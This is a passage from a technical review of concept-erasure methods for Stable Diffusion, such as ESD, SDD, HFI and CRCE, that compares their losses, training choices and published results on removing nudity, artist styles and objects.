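The effect evidently depends as much on the concept as on the setting. At the same η, 100 steps removed Einstein and also cut recognition of three other public figures to 55% on average, while 500 steps barely reduced nudity.

Learning rates also need to be compared with care. ESD's original rate of $10^{-5}$ applies to the model's own weights. Grebe and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher, but they trained a LoRA adapter, a set of small extra matrices added to frozen weights. Adapters usually need higher rates, so the difference doesn't mean that their edit is 100 times stronger.

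Longer training doesn't always erase more, either. Grebe and colleagues' method, GEM, pulls the student towards the prediction for a safe prompt and pushes it away from the prediction for the concept. With the repulsion weight at 0.5, the share of risky prompts that led to nudity rose from 34% after 250 steps to 38% after 500 and 45% after 1,000. With the weight at 1, the share fell from 20% to 13% and then rose to 15%, while the distribution shifted almost twice as far from the original model's.

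Some of this variation is chance. Two tables in Gandikota and colleagues' paper each include a run with the same stated settings, but the results are 37% versus 34% on the risky prompts and 67% versus 59% on a set of simple ones. The paper gives only one figure for each η, so the five-point difference between η = 1 and η = 3 also warrants some caution.

### Early steps or late steps?

ESD trains on noise levels from the whole sampling process. The first steps of sampling fix the layout of a picture and later ones fill in the details, so negative guidance of the same strength can have very different effects at different steps.

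In *Set You Straight*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) first experimented on an unedited model, sampling with ordinary guidance at the start and then flipping its sign for the rest of a 50-step run. In their examples, flipping after about 15 steps turned a doctor into a fashion model, or a man into a woman, and the picture still looked natural. Flipping after only 5 steps ruined the structure, and flipping after 25 changed only fine details.

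Their fine-tuning method, ANT, trains this behaviour into the weights. At late steps, it trains the student to match ESD's negatively guided target. At early steps, the target is the unconditional prediction *plus* η times the concept direction, which at η = 1 is exactly the original model's prediction. Two more loss terms keep the unconditional prediction from changing.

Li and colleagues tried training ESD only on late steps, without the early term, but the early predictions changed anyway and the results were worse. They suspect this happens because the same weights handle every step. If so, choosing which noise levels to train on gives much less control than it seems to, unless another term holds the remaining levels in place.

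A likely drawback of ANT is that a concept consisting mostly of layout or outline may partly survive, because the student still follows the concept while the layout forms. This is my inference from the loss, not a reported result.

GEM does the opposite and trains only on the first 5 to 10 of 28 steps. The two methods conflict less than they seem to, because GEM trains the early steps toward a replacement, such as the prediction for "fully dressed", whereas ESD's target only pushes away from the erased concept. Neither paper tests the same loss on early and late steps separately, so we don't know which steps are better for ESD.

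The length of GEM's window doesn't have a consistent effect either. With 250 training steps and a repulsion weight of 1, lengthening the window from 5 to 10 sampling steps raised nudity on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 13% to 29% and halved the shift in the distribution. With 500 training steps, the same change lowered nudity from 18% to 5% and increased the shift.

### Choosing a value

For an artist's style, η = 1 with ESD-x is the natural starting point because it did well in the user study. If the style still appears after the edit, as Edward Hopper's often did in the test by Kim and colleagues, raising η to 2 or 3 is reasonable, but those values are a guess, since neither group reports results for a style at several strengths. Comparing pictures in the styles of similar artists, made before and after the edit, would show how much the edit damages those styles too.

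No single value of η suits every object. At η = 1, ESD-u cut recognition of French horns from 99.6% to 0.4%, but recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 76% to 49%. A smaller η or a shorter run would probably have been enough to erase the horns. The same setting only reduced recognition of churches from 74% to 54%, so stronger guidance is worth trying for them. For a sharply defined target such as a logo, I would shorten the run before changing anything else. Shakibania and colleagues needed only 30 steps to remove the Coca-Cola logo from Liquid, compared with 1,000 for nudity at the same η.

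For a broad theme, the wording of the training prompt can matter more than η. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" at η = 10, the detector still flagged 27% of images from I2P's shocking prompts, compared with 16% when they erased a list of twenty harmful concepts at η = 1. *AEGIS* offers a possible reason. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's noise predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but hardly at all for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Shakibania and colleagues found that a fuller description of explicit content cut the average detection rate on Emu3-Gen from 28% to 5%. For the Coca-Cola logo, however, the short name worked far better, with a detection rate of 4% compared with 91% for a detailed description of the lettering.

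A longer prompt doesn't always help. When Grebe and colleagues replaced "nudity" with "nudity naked erotic sexual" for ESD on FLUX, the result improved from 56% to 46% on simple prompts but got slightly worse on three other sets. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it makes sense to start at η = 1, try several wordings, and go to 3 only if too much of the concept remains. Going from 3 to 10 is hard to justify unless the model's other abilities hardly matter.

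## What changes when the target is the model's own unconditional prediction?

SDD trains the student to respond to "nudity" as it would to an empty prompt. This target doesn't push the student away from the concept, so there is no erasure strength to choose. In Kim and colleagues' own tests from 2023, SDD removed more nudity than ESD and did much better when they erased twenty concepts at once. But a badly damaged model can have as low an SDD loss as an undamaged one, and long training sometimes damages the model.

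### One training step

Like ESD, SDD uses two copies of Stable Diffusion, but the copies have different jobs. In ESD, the student generates the noisy training images and a frozen teacher supplies the target. In SDD, the teacher generates the images, the student supplies its own target, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program picks a random noise level $t$ and draws a fresh grid of pure noise.
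2. The teacher, prompted with the concept $c$ at a guidance scale of 3, removes noise until it reaches level $t$. The result is $x_t$.
3. The student predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt.
4. The optimiser adjusts the student's cross-attention weights to bring the first prediction closer to the second.
5. The teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the student's.

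The loss in the fourth item is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDD}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \text{sg}\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right)\rVert_2^2$$

where sg stands for "stop-gradient". It means that the program treats the unconditional prediction as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Without it, the optimiser could also lower the loss by moving the unconditional prediction towards the concept, which would make nudity more common in images from an empty prompt.

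With $\bar\theta$ for the teacher's weights, the last item is an exponential moving average (EMA):

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1 - m)\,\theta, \qquad m = 0.999$$

After 1,500 steps, Kim and colleagues keep the teacher as the finished model and discard the student. This reverses the usual practice of discarding the teacher. *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) describes EMA teachers elsewhere in machine learning as a way to steady training.

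The concept fades more slowly from the teacher than from the student, so Kim and colleagues use the teacher to generate the noisy images. The training inputs then continue to show the concept after the student has stopped generating it. ESD lacks this feature, which may explain why it improved little after 500 steps. On the same three "[country] body" prompts, SDD's teacher kept improving after 1,000 steps, and by step 2,000 it produced almost no images that NudeNet rated unsafe.

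### ESD without the push, and with a moving reference

Setting $\eta = 0$ in ESD's negatively guided target leaves only the frozen model's unconditional prediction. SDD's target is also an unconditional prediction, but it comes from the current student instead of the frozen model.

At the first training step the two are identical, so the student's error is the concept direction $d$, and SDD starts by moving the prediction in the same direction as ESD. The methods differ in where the prediction ends up. In the earlier example with two numbers, the prediction for the concept starts at $(0.8, 0.1)$. ESD moves it to $(-0.4, 0.9)$, while SDD moves it to the unconditional prediction, which starts at $(0.2, 0.5)$ but may shift during training.

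Kim and colleagues argue that a target built from guidance has the same weaknesses as guidance, citing the poor results of negative prompts. They write that SDD works regardless of the quality and scale of the guidance, which is true of the target, but the teacher still uses guidance to generate the training images.

SDD's aim is also easier to state in terms of distributions. A sampler that adds fresh noise draws each $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the noise prediction. For two normal distributions with the same variance $s^2$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is

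$$\text{KL} = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2}{2 s^2}$$

The squared error between two noise predictions is, up to a factor that depends on $t$, a divergence between the sampler's next-step distributions under those predictions. A student that matched this target perfectly, and whose unconditional prediction stayed unchanged, would satisfy $P_\theta(x \mid c) = P_{\theta^*}(x)$. This distribution always exists, while the density stated in ESD may not, and the order of tilting and adding noise no longer matters.

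Other losses can replace squared error here. In *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2025) replace the KL divergence with other measures of difference and report that one of these, the Hellinger distance, consistently beat squared error in several scenarios.

Using the unconditional prediction as the target also limits how much of a concept SDD can remove. If 5% of the images from an empty prompt contain nudity, a student that matched this target perfectly would still produce nudity 5% of the time when prompted with "nudity". ESD's target is designed to push the rate below that base rate.

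### Any model that ignores the concept will do

SDD's loss is zero whenever

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

for every noisy image in training. The original model with the concept neatly removed satisfies this condition. So does a network that predicts zero noise for every image and every prompt, although such a network can't draw anything. With a frozen reference, the second network would have a large loss. With the student as its own reference, the loss only measures whether two predictions agree, and not whether either of them is any good.

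The stop-gradient does not keep the unconditional prediction from changing, because it blocks only the direct route by which the loss could change it. As with ESD-x, an update meant for "nudity" can still shift that prediction through the shared weights. In SDD, the shifted prediction then becomes the next target, and nothing returns it to its original value.

Kim and colleagues saw roughly this failure when they continued training after the concept had gone. The student began to draw geometric patterns or plain backgrounds unrelated to the prompt, which they call overfitting. Part of the cause may be the optimiser, a variant of Adam, which divides its updates by the recent size of the gradient. Once the two predictions nearly agree, the gradient from a single training image is mostly noise, but the updates remain fairly large, so the weights drift among the many low-loss solutions. This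 explanation is an inference from the loss and the optimiser, but it fits Kim and colleagues' remedy, which was to reduce the learning rate towards the end of the run.

### What the averaging prevents

The patterns appeared much less in the teacher than in the student. Averaging smooths out random movements of the weights. It also breaks a feedback loop, because a student that has started to draw patterns doesn't immediately train on them.

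Some of the finished model's better image quality may also come simply from a smaller edit. After $N$ steps, the original weights still make up a share $m^N$ of the teacher, or 22% for $m = 0.999$ and 1,500 steps, so the finished model is partly a blend with the unedited one. For shorter runs, Kim and colleagues recommend 1,000 steps with $m = 0.998$, which leaves 14%.

In the paper's sample pictures, when the concept to erase was Thomas Kinkade's style, the student lost the style within 300 steps and then drifted far from the original picture. The teacher took about 1,000 steps to lose it but kept the countryside that the prompt asked for. For "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh", the student ended up producing photographs of sunflowers, while the teacher still produced paintings, without Van Gogh's style. But the paper gives no scores for the student. It also doesn't compare the teacher with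 a student stopped at 300 steps, or with one whose weight changes had been scaled down, so we can't tell from the pictures how much of the benefit requires averaging.

Averaging can't remove a steady drift, because the teacher eventually follows the student. Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) found such a failure when they tested SDD independently in *All but One*. When they erased nudity, the images began to collapse into army scenes at around 1,000 steps, and the model broke down completely at 2,000. Kim and colleagues, however, show good pictures from the teacher at 2,000 steps. The learning rate could explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues' quick recipe keeps it constant, which would be riskier in a long run, but Hong and colleagues don't specify which recipe they used.

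They also generated 1,000 pictures of random objects with each edited model and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, to compare them with the original model's pictures from the same random seeds.

| Method | NudeNet's nudity score | SSIM | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.69 | – | 13.59 |
| ESD | 0.04 | 0.231 | 14.27 |
| SDD | 0.05 | 0.309 | 14.11 |
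| Kumari's *Ablating Concepts* | 0.45 | 0.657 | 13.68 |
| *All but One* | 0.33 | 0.762 | 13.19 |

SDD preserved the layout of unrelated images only slightly better than ESD did, and their FID scores were nearly the same. The two methods with much higher similarity to the original images also left far more nudity, so the table mostly shows a tradeoff between preserving unrelated images and removing nudity.

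Hong and colleagues' method adds the anchor that SDD lacks. A second loss term penalises any difference between the student's unconditional prediction and that of the frozen original:

$$\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\rVert_2^2$$

This rules out a network that predicts zero for everything. A large $\lambda$ also weakens the erasure, and part of the gain in similarity comes from training different weights (the output layers of the attention blocks). The result therefore does not isolate the effect of the anchor.

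### Erasing several concepts in one run

Kim and colleagues extended SDD to lists of concepts. They used the twenty harmful concepts from the SLD paper, including hate, suicide, drug use and vandalism. At each training step, the program picks one concept, and the teacher generates the noisy image from that concept alone. The student then trains on a single prompt that joins all twenty.

This works because the text encoder gives each token its own vector. If the noisy image shows violence, the cross-attention layers can put most of their weight on the word "violence". Kim and colleagues also tried generating the images from all twenty concepts at once and found it less effective, though they give no numbers. They suspect that more detailed prompts produce less varied images.

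Their argument against ESD in this setting is that the directions of several concepts can cancel. If the joined prompt has the direction $d_{\text{list}}$, ESD's target is $u - \eta\,d_{\text{list}}$, where $u$ is the unconditional prediction. When the directions cancel, the target is almost the same as $u$, so there is almost no push away from the concepts.

SDD depends on the same direction, which undermines this argument. Its error at the start of training is exactly $d_{\text{list}}$, so if the concepts' directions cancelled, SDD would have nothing to correct. Generating each image from one concept should reduce cancellation whichever target the student learns. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they generated the images for ESD's twenty-concept run, so SDD's advantage could come from the images as much as from the target. The ESD model that Gandikota and colleagues trained on the same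 list as one long prompt also did fairly well, which would be unlikely if cancellation were strong.

A joint run also gives each concept less training. With 2,000 steps, the longest schedule in the paper, each of the twenty concepts gets about 100 noisy images, whereas nudity alone gets 1,500 in the standard run. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing concepts progressively is significantly more effective than erasing them all at once. Kim and colleagues did not try erasing concepts in stages with SDD.

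### How well it worked in 2023

Kim and colleagues measured nudity with the "[country] body" test described earlier. For the twenty concepts, they generated 23,515 images, five for each I2P prompt, and counted those that the Q16 classifier labeled inappropriate. They computed FID, LPIPS and CLIP scores on images generated from 30,000 COCO captions.

| Erased | Method | Unsafe, "body" prompts | Harmful, I2P | FID | LPIPS | CLIP |
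|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Unedited | 74.18% | 24.42% | 21.35 | – | 0.277 |
| nudity | SLD, maximum | 4.30% | – | 13.63 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| | ESD-x-3 | 14.32% | – | 13.81 | 0.159 | 0.269 |
| | SDD | 1.68% | – | 15.42 | 0.180 | 0.267 |
| twenty concepts | SLD, maximum | 56.78% | 5.19% | 21.73 | 0.438 | 0.257 |
| | ESD-x-3 | 47.38% | 13.04% | 16.41 | 0.204 | 0.263 |
| | SDD | 12.62% | 5.03% | 15.14 | 0.244 | 0.256 |

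In the nudity test, SDD left 84 unsafe images out of 5,000, compared with 716 for ESD-x-3, but it did slightly worse on all three measures of image quality. The test somewhat favours SDD, because Kim and colleagues chose its 1,500 steps by looking at three prompts of the same "[country] body" form. SLD also had a small advantage, because they gave it "nudity, sexual" as the unwanted concept and gave ESD and SDD only "nudity".

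SDD's results were more mixed when it erased twenty concepts. It again left far fewer unsafe images than the other methods on the "body" prompts, but 7.5 times as many as when it erased nudity alone. On I2P, it beat ESD-x-3 clearly but SLD's maximum setting by only 0.16 percentage points. SDD also degraded images for other prompts more than ESD-x-3 did. Its images differed more from the original model's, and they matched their captions less well than real COCO photographs do (0.256 against 0.269).

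These FIDs are not comparable with the ESD paper's. The SDD group itself did not reproduce the improvement over the unedited model when it repeated the nudity test in 2024 with 10,000 captions. SDD's FID was slightly worse, at 17.36 compared with 16.64 for the unedited model.

### Replacing the word with human ratings

A single word may be a poor description of what people want removed. Stable Diffusion often responds to the prompt "Van Gogh" with portraits of the painter, so part of the training goes into erasing his face. Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), the SDD group's 2024 method, replaces the word with a token learned from people's judgments. This token improved ESD's nudity results in the comparison of layers.

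It begins with 1,000 images that the original model generates from simple prompts about the concept. For nudity, the five raters worked from written definitions, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). For artists' styles and for bleeding, where clear definitions are harder to write, people ranked five images at a time from most to least typical.

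A small network, the reward model, then learns to predict these judgments from an image's CLIP embedding. For the rankings, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that people rank one image above another:

$$P(x^+ \text{ above } x^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x^+) - r(x^-))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and each ranking of five images provides ten such pairs.

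The reward model scores all 1,000 images, and the program keeps the top 50. Textual inversion, a technique for teaching a generator a new "word" from pictures, then finds the token vector $v^*$ that best makes the frozen model reproduce those 50 images. Finally, SDD runs as before with $v^*$ in place of the concept's name, both when the teacher generates images and when the student trains. Users will not type $v^*$, so the method works only if the edit spreads from this vector to ordinary words.

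Kim and colleagues also changed how often training uses each noise level. They found that the distance between the conditional and unconditional predictions, which is the square root of SDD's loss, was largest in the middle of the sampling process. They therefore drew $t/T$ from a Beta(3, 3) distribution, which puts 79% of the training steps in the middle half of the noise levels, instead of the 50% that uniform sampling would give. In preliminary runs, concentrating training on nearly finished images degraded the model, and concentrating it on the noisiest ones removed less of the concept.

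The new schedule did not visibly improve nudity removal. Plain SDD left 2.78% of images unsafe in the 2024 paper, compared with 1.68% in the 2023 paper on the same kind of prompt. The 2024 version also used a different weight decay, and neither paper repeated its runs, so the schedule may not have caused the increase.

The learned token made a clearer difference:

| Method | Unsafe, "body" prompts | Exposed body parts | Q16 after erasing "bleeding" | FID | CLIP |
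|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.18% | 32.14% | 65.77% | 16.64 | 0.275 |
| ESD-u-3 | 4.44% | 0.48% | – | 18.50 | 0.262 |
| ESD-u-3 with HFI | 0.80% | 0.46% | – | 18.62 | 0.262 |
| SDD | 2.78% | 0.60% | 30.84% | 17.36 | 0.266 |
| SDD with HFI | 0.28% | 0.32% | 23.36% | 17.02 | 0.264 |

SDD with HFI left 14 unsafe images out of 5,000, down from 139 with the plain word. The gap was much smaller for actual nudity, 16 images against 30, and by that count ESD-u-3 did slightly better than plain SDD. HFI therefore mostly removed suggestive pictures. For bleeding, Kim and colleagues used I2P's "shocking" prompts and the Q16 detector. Q16 gives many false alarms, so the remaining 23% probably overstates how many images are disturbing.

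For styles, they used the artist-recognition test described earlier and also measured how often the result looked like a photograph even though the prompt asked for a painting. Each cell gives the share recognised as the artist's, then the share that looked like photographs. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Van Gogh | Afremov | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.9 / 2.9 | 99.9 / 0.6 | 97.6 / 2.2 |
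| ESD-x-1 | 45.0 / 15.9 | 13.5 / 25.4 | 64.4 / 7.2 |
| ESD-x-1 with HFI | 22.5 / 20.4 | 19.0 / 57.2 | 14.3 / 17.4 |
| SDD | 20.6 / 25.5 | 9.9 / 8.2 | 40.4 / 41.1 |
| SDD with HFI | 9.5 / 5.1 | 8.8 / 3.0 | 19.8 / 27.9 |

The classifier chose among ten artists, so guessing would give about 10%. SDD with HFI reached that level for Van Gogh and Afremov. Plain SDD removed more of each style than ESD-x-1 did, but it turned 41% of the "Hopper" paintings into photographs. The empty prompt explains this well, because an image with no description need not be a painting. A student that treats "Edward Hopper" as no description can therefore lose the medium along with the style. The learned token reduced the problem, probably because it describes the artist's style more narrowly than the name does.

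Human judgment accounts for only part of this gain. Kim and colleagues also learned a token from randomly chosen images without ratings. For styles, artist recognition was only 3.2 percentage points higher with this token than with the one learned from ratings, so most of the improvement over the plain name came from using a learned token at all. The ratings mattered more for nudity, where the unsafe share was 1.74 points higher without them (about 2.0% instead of 0.28%).

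### Is an empty prompt the right destination?

Kim and colleagues chose the empty prompt partly because it avoids having to pick a replacement concept. Kumari's *Ablating Concepts* uses nearly the same loss but replaces each concept with a broader one that someone has to choose, and there was no obvious choice for "nudity" or "violence".

Later experiments mostly favour choosing a specific target over using the unconditional prediction. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares several targets for erasing objects such as a breed of dog. An empty prompt, which gives the unconditional prediction, preserved other concepts about as well as an unrelated concept did. Of these three, a closely related concept, such as "dog" for "English springer", preserved them best in all five groups tested. A synonym changed other concepts even less, but it was also the least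 effective at erasing the intended concept.

*UnHype* (2026), which trains one network to generate small weight changes for another, found a larger difference. With targets such as "a sports ball" for "golf ball", the erased images became plausible substitutes, but with an empty prompt as the target for the same object classes, they collapsed into textures and visual noise, and related concepts degraded in every class. This collapse looks much like the patterns from SDD's over-trained students. Because *UnHype* is a very different method, the similarity suggests that the empty target contributes to the collapse and that the moving reference may not be the only cause.

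Even so, training toward the unconditional prediction may affect unrelated concepts less than ESD's negative guidance does. *SuMa* (2025) argues that mapping a concept to a target gives training a clear direction, whereas pushing away from the concept can affect unrelated ones. It cites studies in which *Ablating Concepts* had better image quality than ESD. But those studies used a related concept as the target rather than the unconditional prediction, and in the SDD group's own nudity tests, SDD had a worse LPIPS than ESD-x-3 in both 2023 and 2024.

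Later work has kept SDD's basic idea more than its exact loss. A survey, *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), describes the general erasing loss for diffusion models as matching "an unconditional or safe teacher", and pairs it with a second loss on concepts to keep. In *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), the student also learns from a copy of the model on one concept at a time, but each concept has its own trained teacher, and another teacher keeps the student close to the original model. The method adjusts how much training time goes to erasing and preserving according to how well each concept has been erased so far.

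## What else does the model lose, and how do later methods limit the damage?

ESD and SDD train only on the concept's name, and neither loss has a term to preserve other concepts, such as dogs, trucks and painters. An average score over COCO captions can easily hide the loss of one kind of object, so Gandikota and colleagues tested the ten Imagenette classes separately. They trained ten ESD-u models at η = 1, each to erase one class, and generated images of all ten classes with each model. They counted an image as correct only if ResNet-50's top prediction among ImageNet's 1,000 classes matched the intended class.

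| Class erased | Points lost by the other nine | Erased class, before | Erased class, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 26.4 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Garbage truck | 25.9 | 85.4% | 10.4% |
| Cassette player | 20.6 | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| English springer | 14.0 | 92.5% | 6.2% |
| Gas pump | 12.0 | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Tench (a fish) | 11.6 | 78.4% | 9.6% |
| Chain saw | 11.4 | 66.0% | 6.0% |
| Parachute | 10.6 | 98.0% | 23.8% |
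| Golf ball | 10.5 | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Church | 7.1 | 73.8% | 54.2% |
| Average | 15.0 | 78.2% | 12.6% |

Erasing one class lowered the classifier's average accuracy on the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. Most of the ten classes nearly vanished when erased, but the classifier still recognised a church in more than half of the images generated after "church" was erased. According to Gandikota and colleagues, ESD sometimes removes only a distinctive part, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes, and leaves the rest of the object. A likely reason is that the concept direction contains what the word adds to an average picture, and a cross distinguishes a church more clearly than its walls do.

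The church model erased least and harmed the other classes least, and the French horn model did the most of both, but between these extremes more erasure didn't always mean more damage. The golf ball model removed 94% of recognisable golf balls and lowered the other classes' average score by 10.5 points, while the garbage truck model removed 88% of its target and lowered the others' average by 25.9 points. The published table only gives an average over the nine remaining classes, so we can't tell which of them were harmed.

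### Where the damage comes from

A little calculus separates two causes. Write $e$ for the student's error on the concept's name, $J_c$ for the matrix of derivatives of that prediction with respect to the weights, and $J_r$ for the same matrix for some other prompt $r$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\ell$ changes the prediction for the other prompt by approximately

$$-\,\ell\, J_r J_c^{\top} e$$

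up to a constant factor. The product $J_r J_c^{\top}$ measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If they share nothing, the other prompt is safe. ESD's loss has no term that would pull the prediction for $r$ back once it has moved.

The other factor is the error, which depends on the target. It starts at $(1+\eta)$ times the concept direction for ESD and at one times the concept direction for an empty-prompt target. If the target for "English springer" is the prediction for "dog", the error starts as only the difference between the predictions for that breed and for dogs in general. Adam makes the first few steps similar in size for all these targets, but a student with a more distant target still has to keep changing for longer.

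ESD's target also steers the student away from the erased concept without specifying what should replace it. The target gives the student a prediction for every noisy image, but that prediction need not match the original model's response to any prompt, so nobody can know in advance what the model will draw in place of the church.

### Which concepts suffer?

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* measures the damage to individual concepts. Its test set, NetFive, contains 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups of related concepts, such as French horn, bassoon, trombone, oboe and saxophone. The experiment erases one concept with an empty prompt as the target, generates 500 images of each of the 25, and counts how often the correct class is among a classifier's top five predictions.

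Erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. Erasing "English springer" sharply reduced recognition of other dogs but had little effect on most vehicles and instruments. Erasing concept A could also harm concept B more than erasing B harmed A. Two concepts, "bell cote" (a small bell tower) and "oboe", were damaged whatever was erased, even when the target was "Taylor Swift" or "nudity". The original model had drawn them recognisably only about 60% of the time, so weakly learned concepts may be the most fragile. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, with "projector" in place of "oboe".

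ESD's results are hard to reconcile with such clear boundaries. None of the other nine Imagenette classes is closely related to the French horn, yet erasing it lowered accuracy on them by 26 points. The top-five measure is more lenient than the top-one measure used in the ESD test, which may explain part of the gap. ESD's more distant target and its choice of layers may explain more of it.

The concepts closest together in the model are also not always the ones a person would consider most similar. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) measured distances between the CLIP text vectors that Stable Diffusion uses. "Dog" was closer to "cat" (0.42) and "pig" (0.47) than to "service dog" (0.53) or "guide dog" (0.54). If erasing "dog" also affects concepts with similar vectors, it could therefore damage the model's images of cats without removing all images of dogs.

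### Holding the empty prompt still

One repair, which Hong and colleagues added in *All but One*, is a penalty that keeps the unconditional prediction from drifting. Guidance uses that prediction for every prompt, so the penalty helps even with prompts that nobody thought to list. Hong and colleagues mainly objected that, after editing with ESD or SDD, the same random seed gave a differently arranged picture, even for unrelated objects.

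The rest of their loss changes only the guidance term. With $d$ for the frozen model's concept direction and $\gamma = 7.5$, it is

$$\lVert \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \text{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t))\right] - (\gamma d + s)\rVert_2^2$$

where $s$ is a correction built from other words. For nudity, Hong and colleagues subtracted the direction for "sexual" with a weight of 7.5 and added those for "bikini" and "pants" with a weight of 6.5 each. They kept only the largest 5% of the values in each direction, so that the correction would carry the main feature of a word without its wider associations. This target still contains a push away from something, but it differs from ESD's because the direction for "nudity" itself keeps its positive sign. Hong and colleagues report that subtracting the erased concept alone had only a minimal effect.

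Hong and colleagues trained their model for 200 steps, compared with ESD's 1,000. Its CLIP score on COCO captions was 0.2762, almost the same as the unedited model's 0.2765, while ESD's fell to 0.2619. Their method also preserved layout much better than ESD, but it left far more nudity. A fair comparison would stop ESD's training at the same nudity score, and they don't report one.

It is also unclear how strongly the training penalized changes to the unconditional prediction. The penalty's weight is 5 in the main text and 1 in the supplement, yet according to the discussion, a weight of 1.5 already overwhelms the erasure. The method did poorly on art, where it either removed most painting styles indiscriminately or removed too little of the intended one.

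### Listing the synonyms and the neighbours

The alternative is to list what should go and what should stay. Xue and colleagues asked a language model, OpenAI's o1, for two lists for each concept. One has 15 expressions that lead to the same thing, such as "stallion" and "racehorse" for "horse". The other has 15 neighbours to keep, such as "mule" and "zebra". The language model also rates its certainty about each entry, which becomes a weight $w$ between 0.2 and 1. CRCE adds both lists to ESD's loss:

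$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c') - \epsilon_{\text{target}}(c)\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} w_r\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\rVert_2^2$$

The middle term trains the model's prediction for each synonym $c'$ towards the negatively guided target for the original word. The last term, which ESD's loss lacks, keeps the prediction for each neighbour $r$ close to the frozen model's. At each step, the program draws $M = 5$ synonyms and $N = 3$ neighbours at random.

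Xue and colleagues tested CRCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. They trained on ten entries from each list and kept five for testing. They used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to check whether each image showed the requested thing. They chose ESD-x for comparison because ESD-u had damaged too much in preliminary runs.

| Category | Method | Erased concept | Unseen synonyms | Unseen neighbours |
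|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Unedited | 83.3% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| | ESD-x | 3.3% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| | CRCE | 1.3% | 26.3% | 79.6% |
| Characters | Unedited | 88.3% | 30.1% | 86.8% |
| | ESD-x | 3.3% | 7.7% | 71.2% |
| | CRCE | 0.0% | 7.5% | 80.3% |
| Celebrities | Unedited | 90.9% | 17.9% | 93.2% |
| | ESD-x | 1.8% | 10.8% | 68.4% |
| | CRCE | 1.8% | 1.3% | 87.0% |

CRCE convincingly protects neighbours, the people who resemble or work alongside the erased celebrity. It lost 6 points on them, while ESD-x lost 25. The neighbours in the last column did not appear in training, so the protection extends beyond the people on the training list.

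The gain on synonyms is less reliable. Characters show almost no gain, partly because indirect descriptions rarely produced the character even before erasure. For objects, the gain depends heavily on how many synonyms and neighbours the program draws per step. Xue and colleagues tried all sixteen combinations of 1, 3, 5 and 10. With equal numbers of each, the judge recognised 48% to 56% of the unseen synonyms, which is worse than plain ESD-x. Most unequal combinations gave 31% to 38%, and only the chosen setting reached 26%. Xue and colleagues attribute the poor results to conflicting signals from large lists, but one of each did as badly as ten of each, so there must be another cause. Fifteen of the sixteen combinations did beat ESD-x on neighbours.

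Erasing a list of synonyms can also damage other concepts. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, their list included "Gotham City antagonist". Stable Diffusion associates Gotham City so strongly with Batman that the edited model could no longer draw him either.

### Keeping the weights close to the original

Any list of things to retain is incomplete, and a picture or prompt chosen for retention might reteach the model part of the erased concept. In *AEGIS*, Li and colleagues use no retention data and instead penalise the distance between the student's weights and the original ones, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$.

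A plain penalty of this kind would resist every useful change as well, so AEGIS applies it selectively. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta^*$ the gradient of the penalty. If the next erasing step would not carry the weights further out along the line from the original, AEGIS ignores the penalty. Otherwise the combined gradient is

$$g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

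where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model had two weights that have already moved by $(2, 0)$, and the erasing gradient is $(-1, -1)$, so plain descent would move them in the direction $(1, 1)$. With $\omega = 1$ the formula gives $(0, -1)$, and the weights move in the direction $(0, 1)$ instead. They continue to reduce the erasing loss, but only sideways. AEGIS keeps $\omega$ small at the start of training, when the weights need freedom to move, and adjusts it as training goes on.

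The erasing loss keeps ESD's negative guidance but replaces the word in it. With $u$ for the frozen model's unconditional prediction, the target is

$$u - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c', t) - u\right]$$

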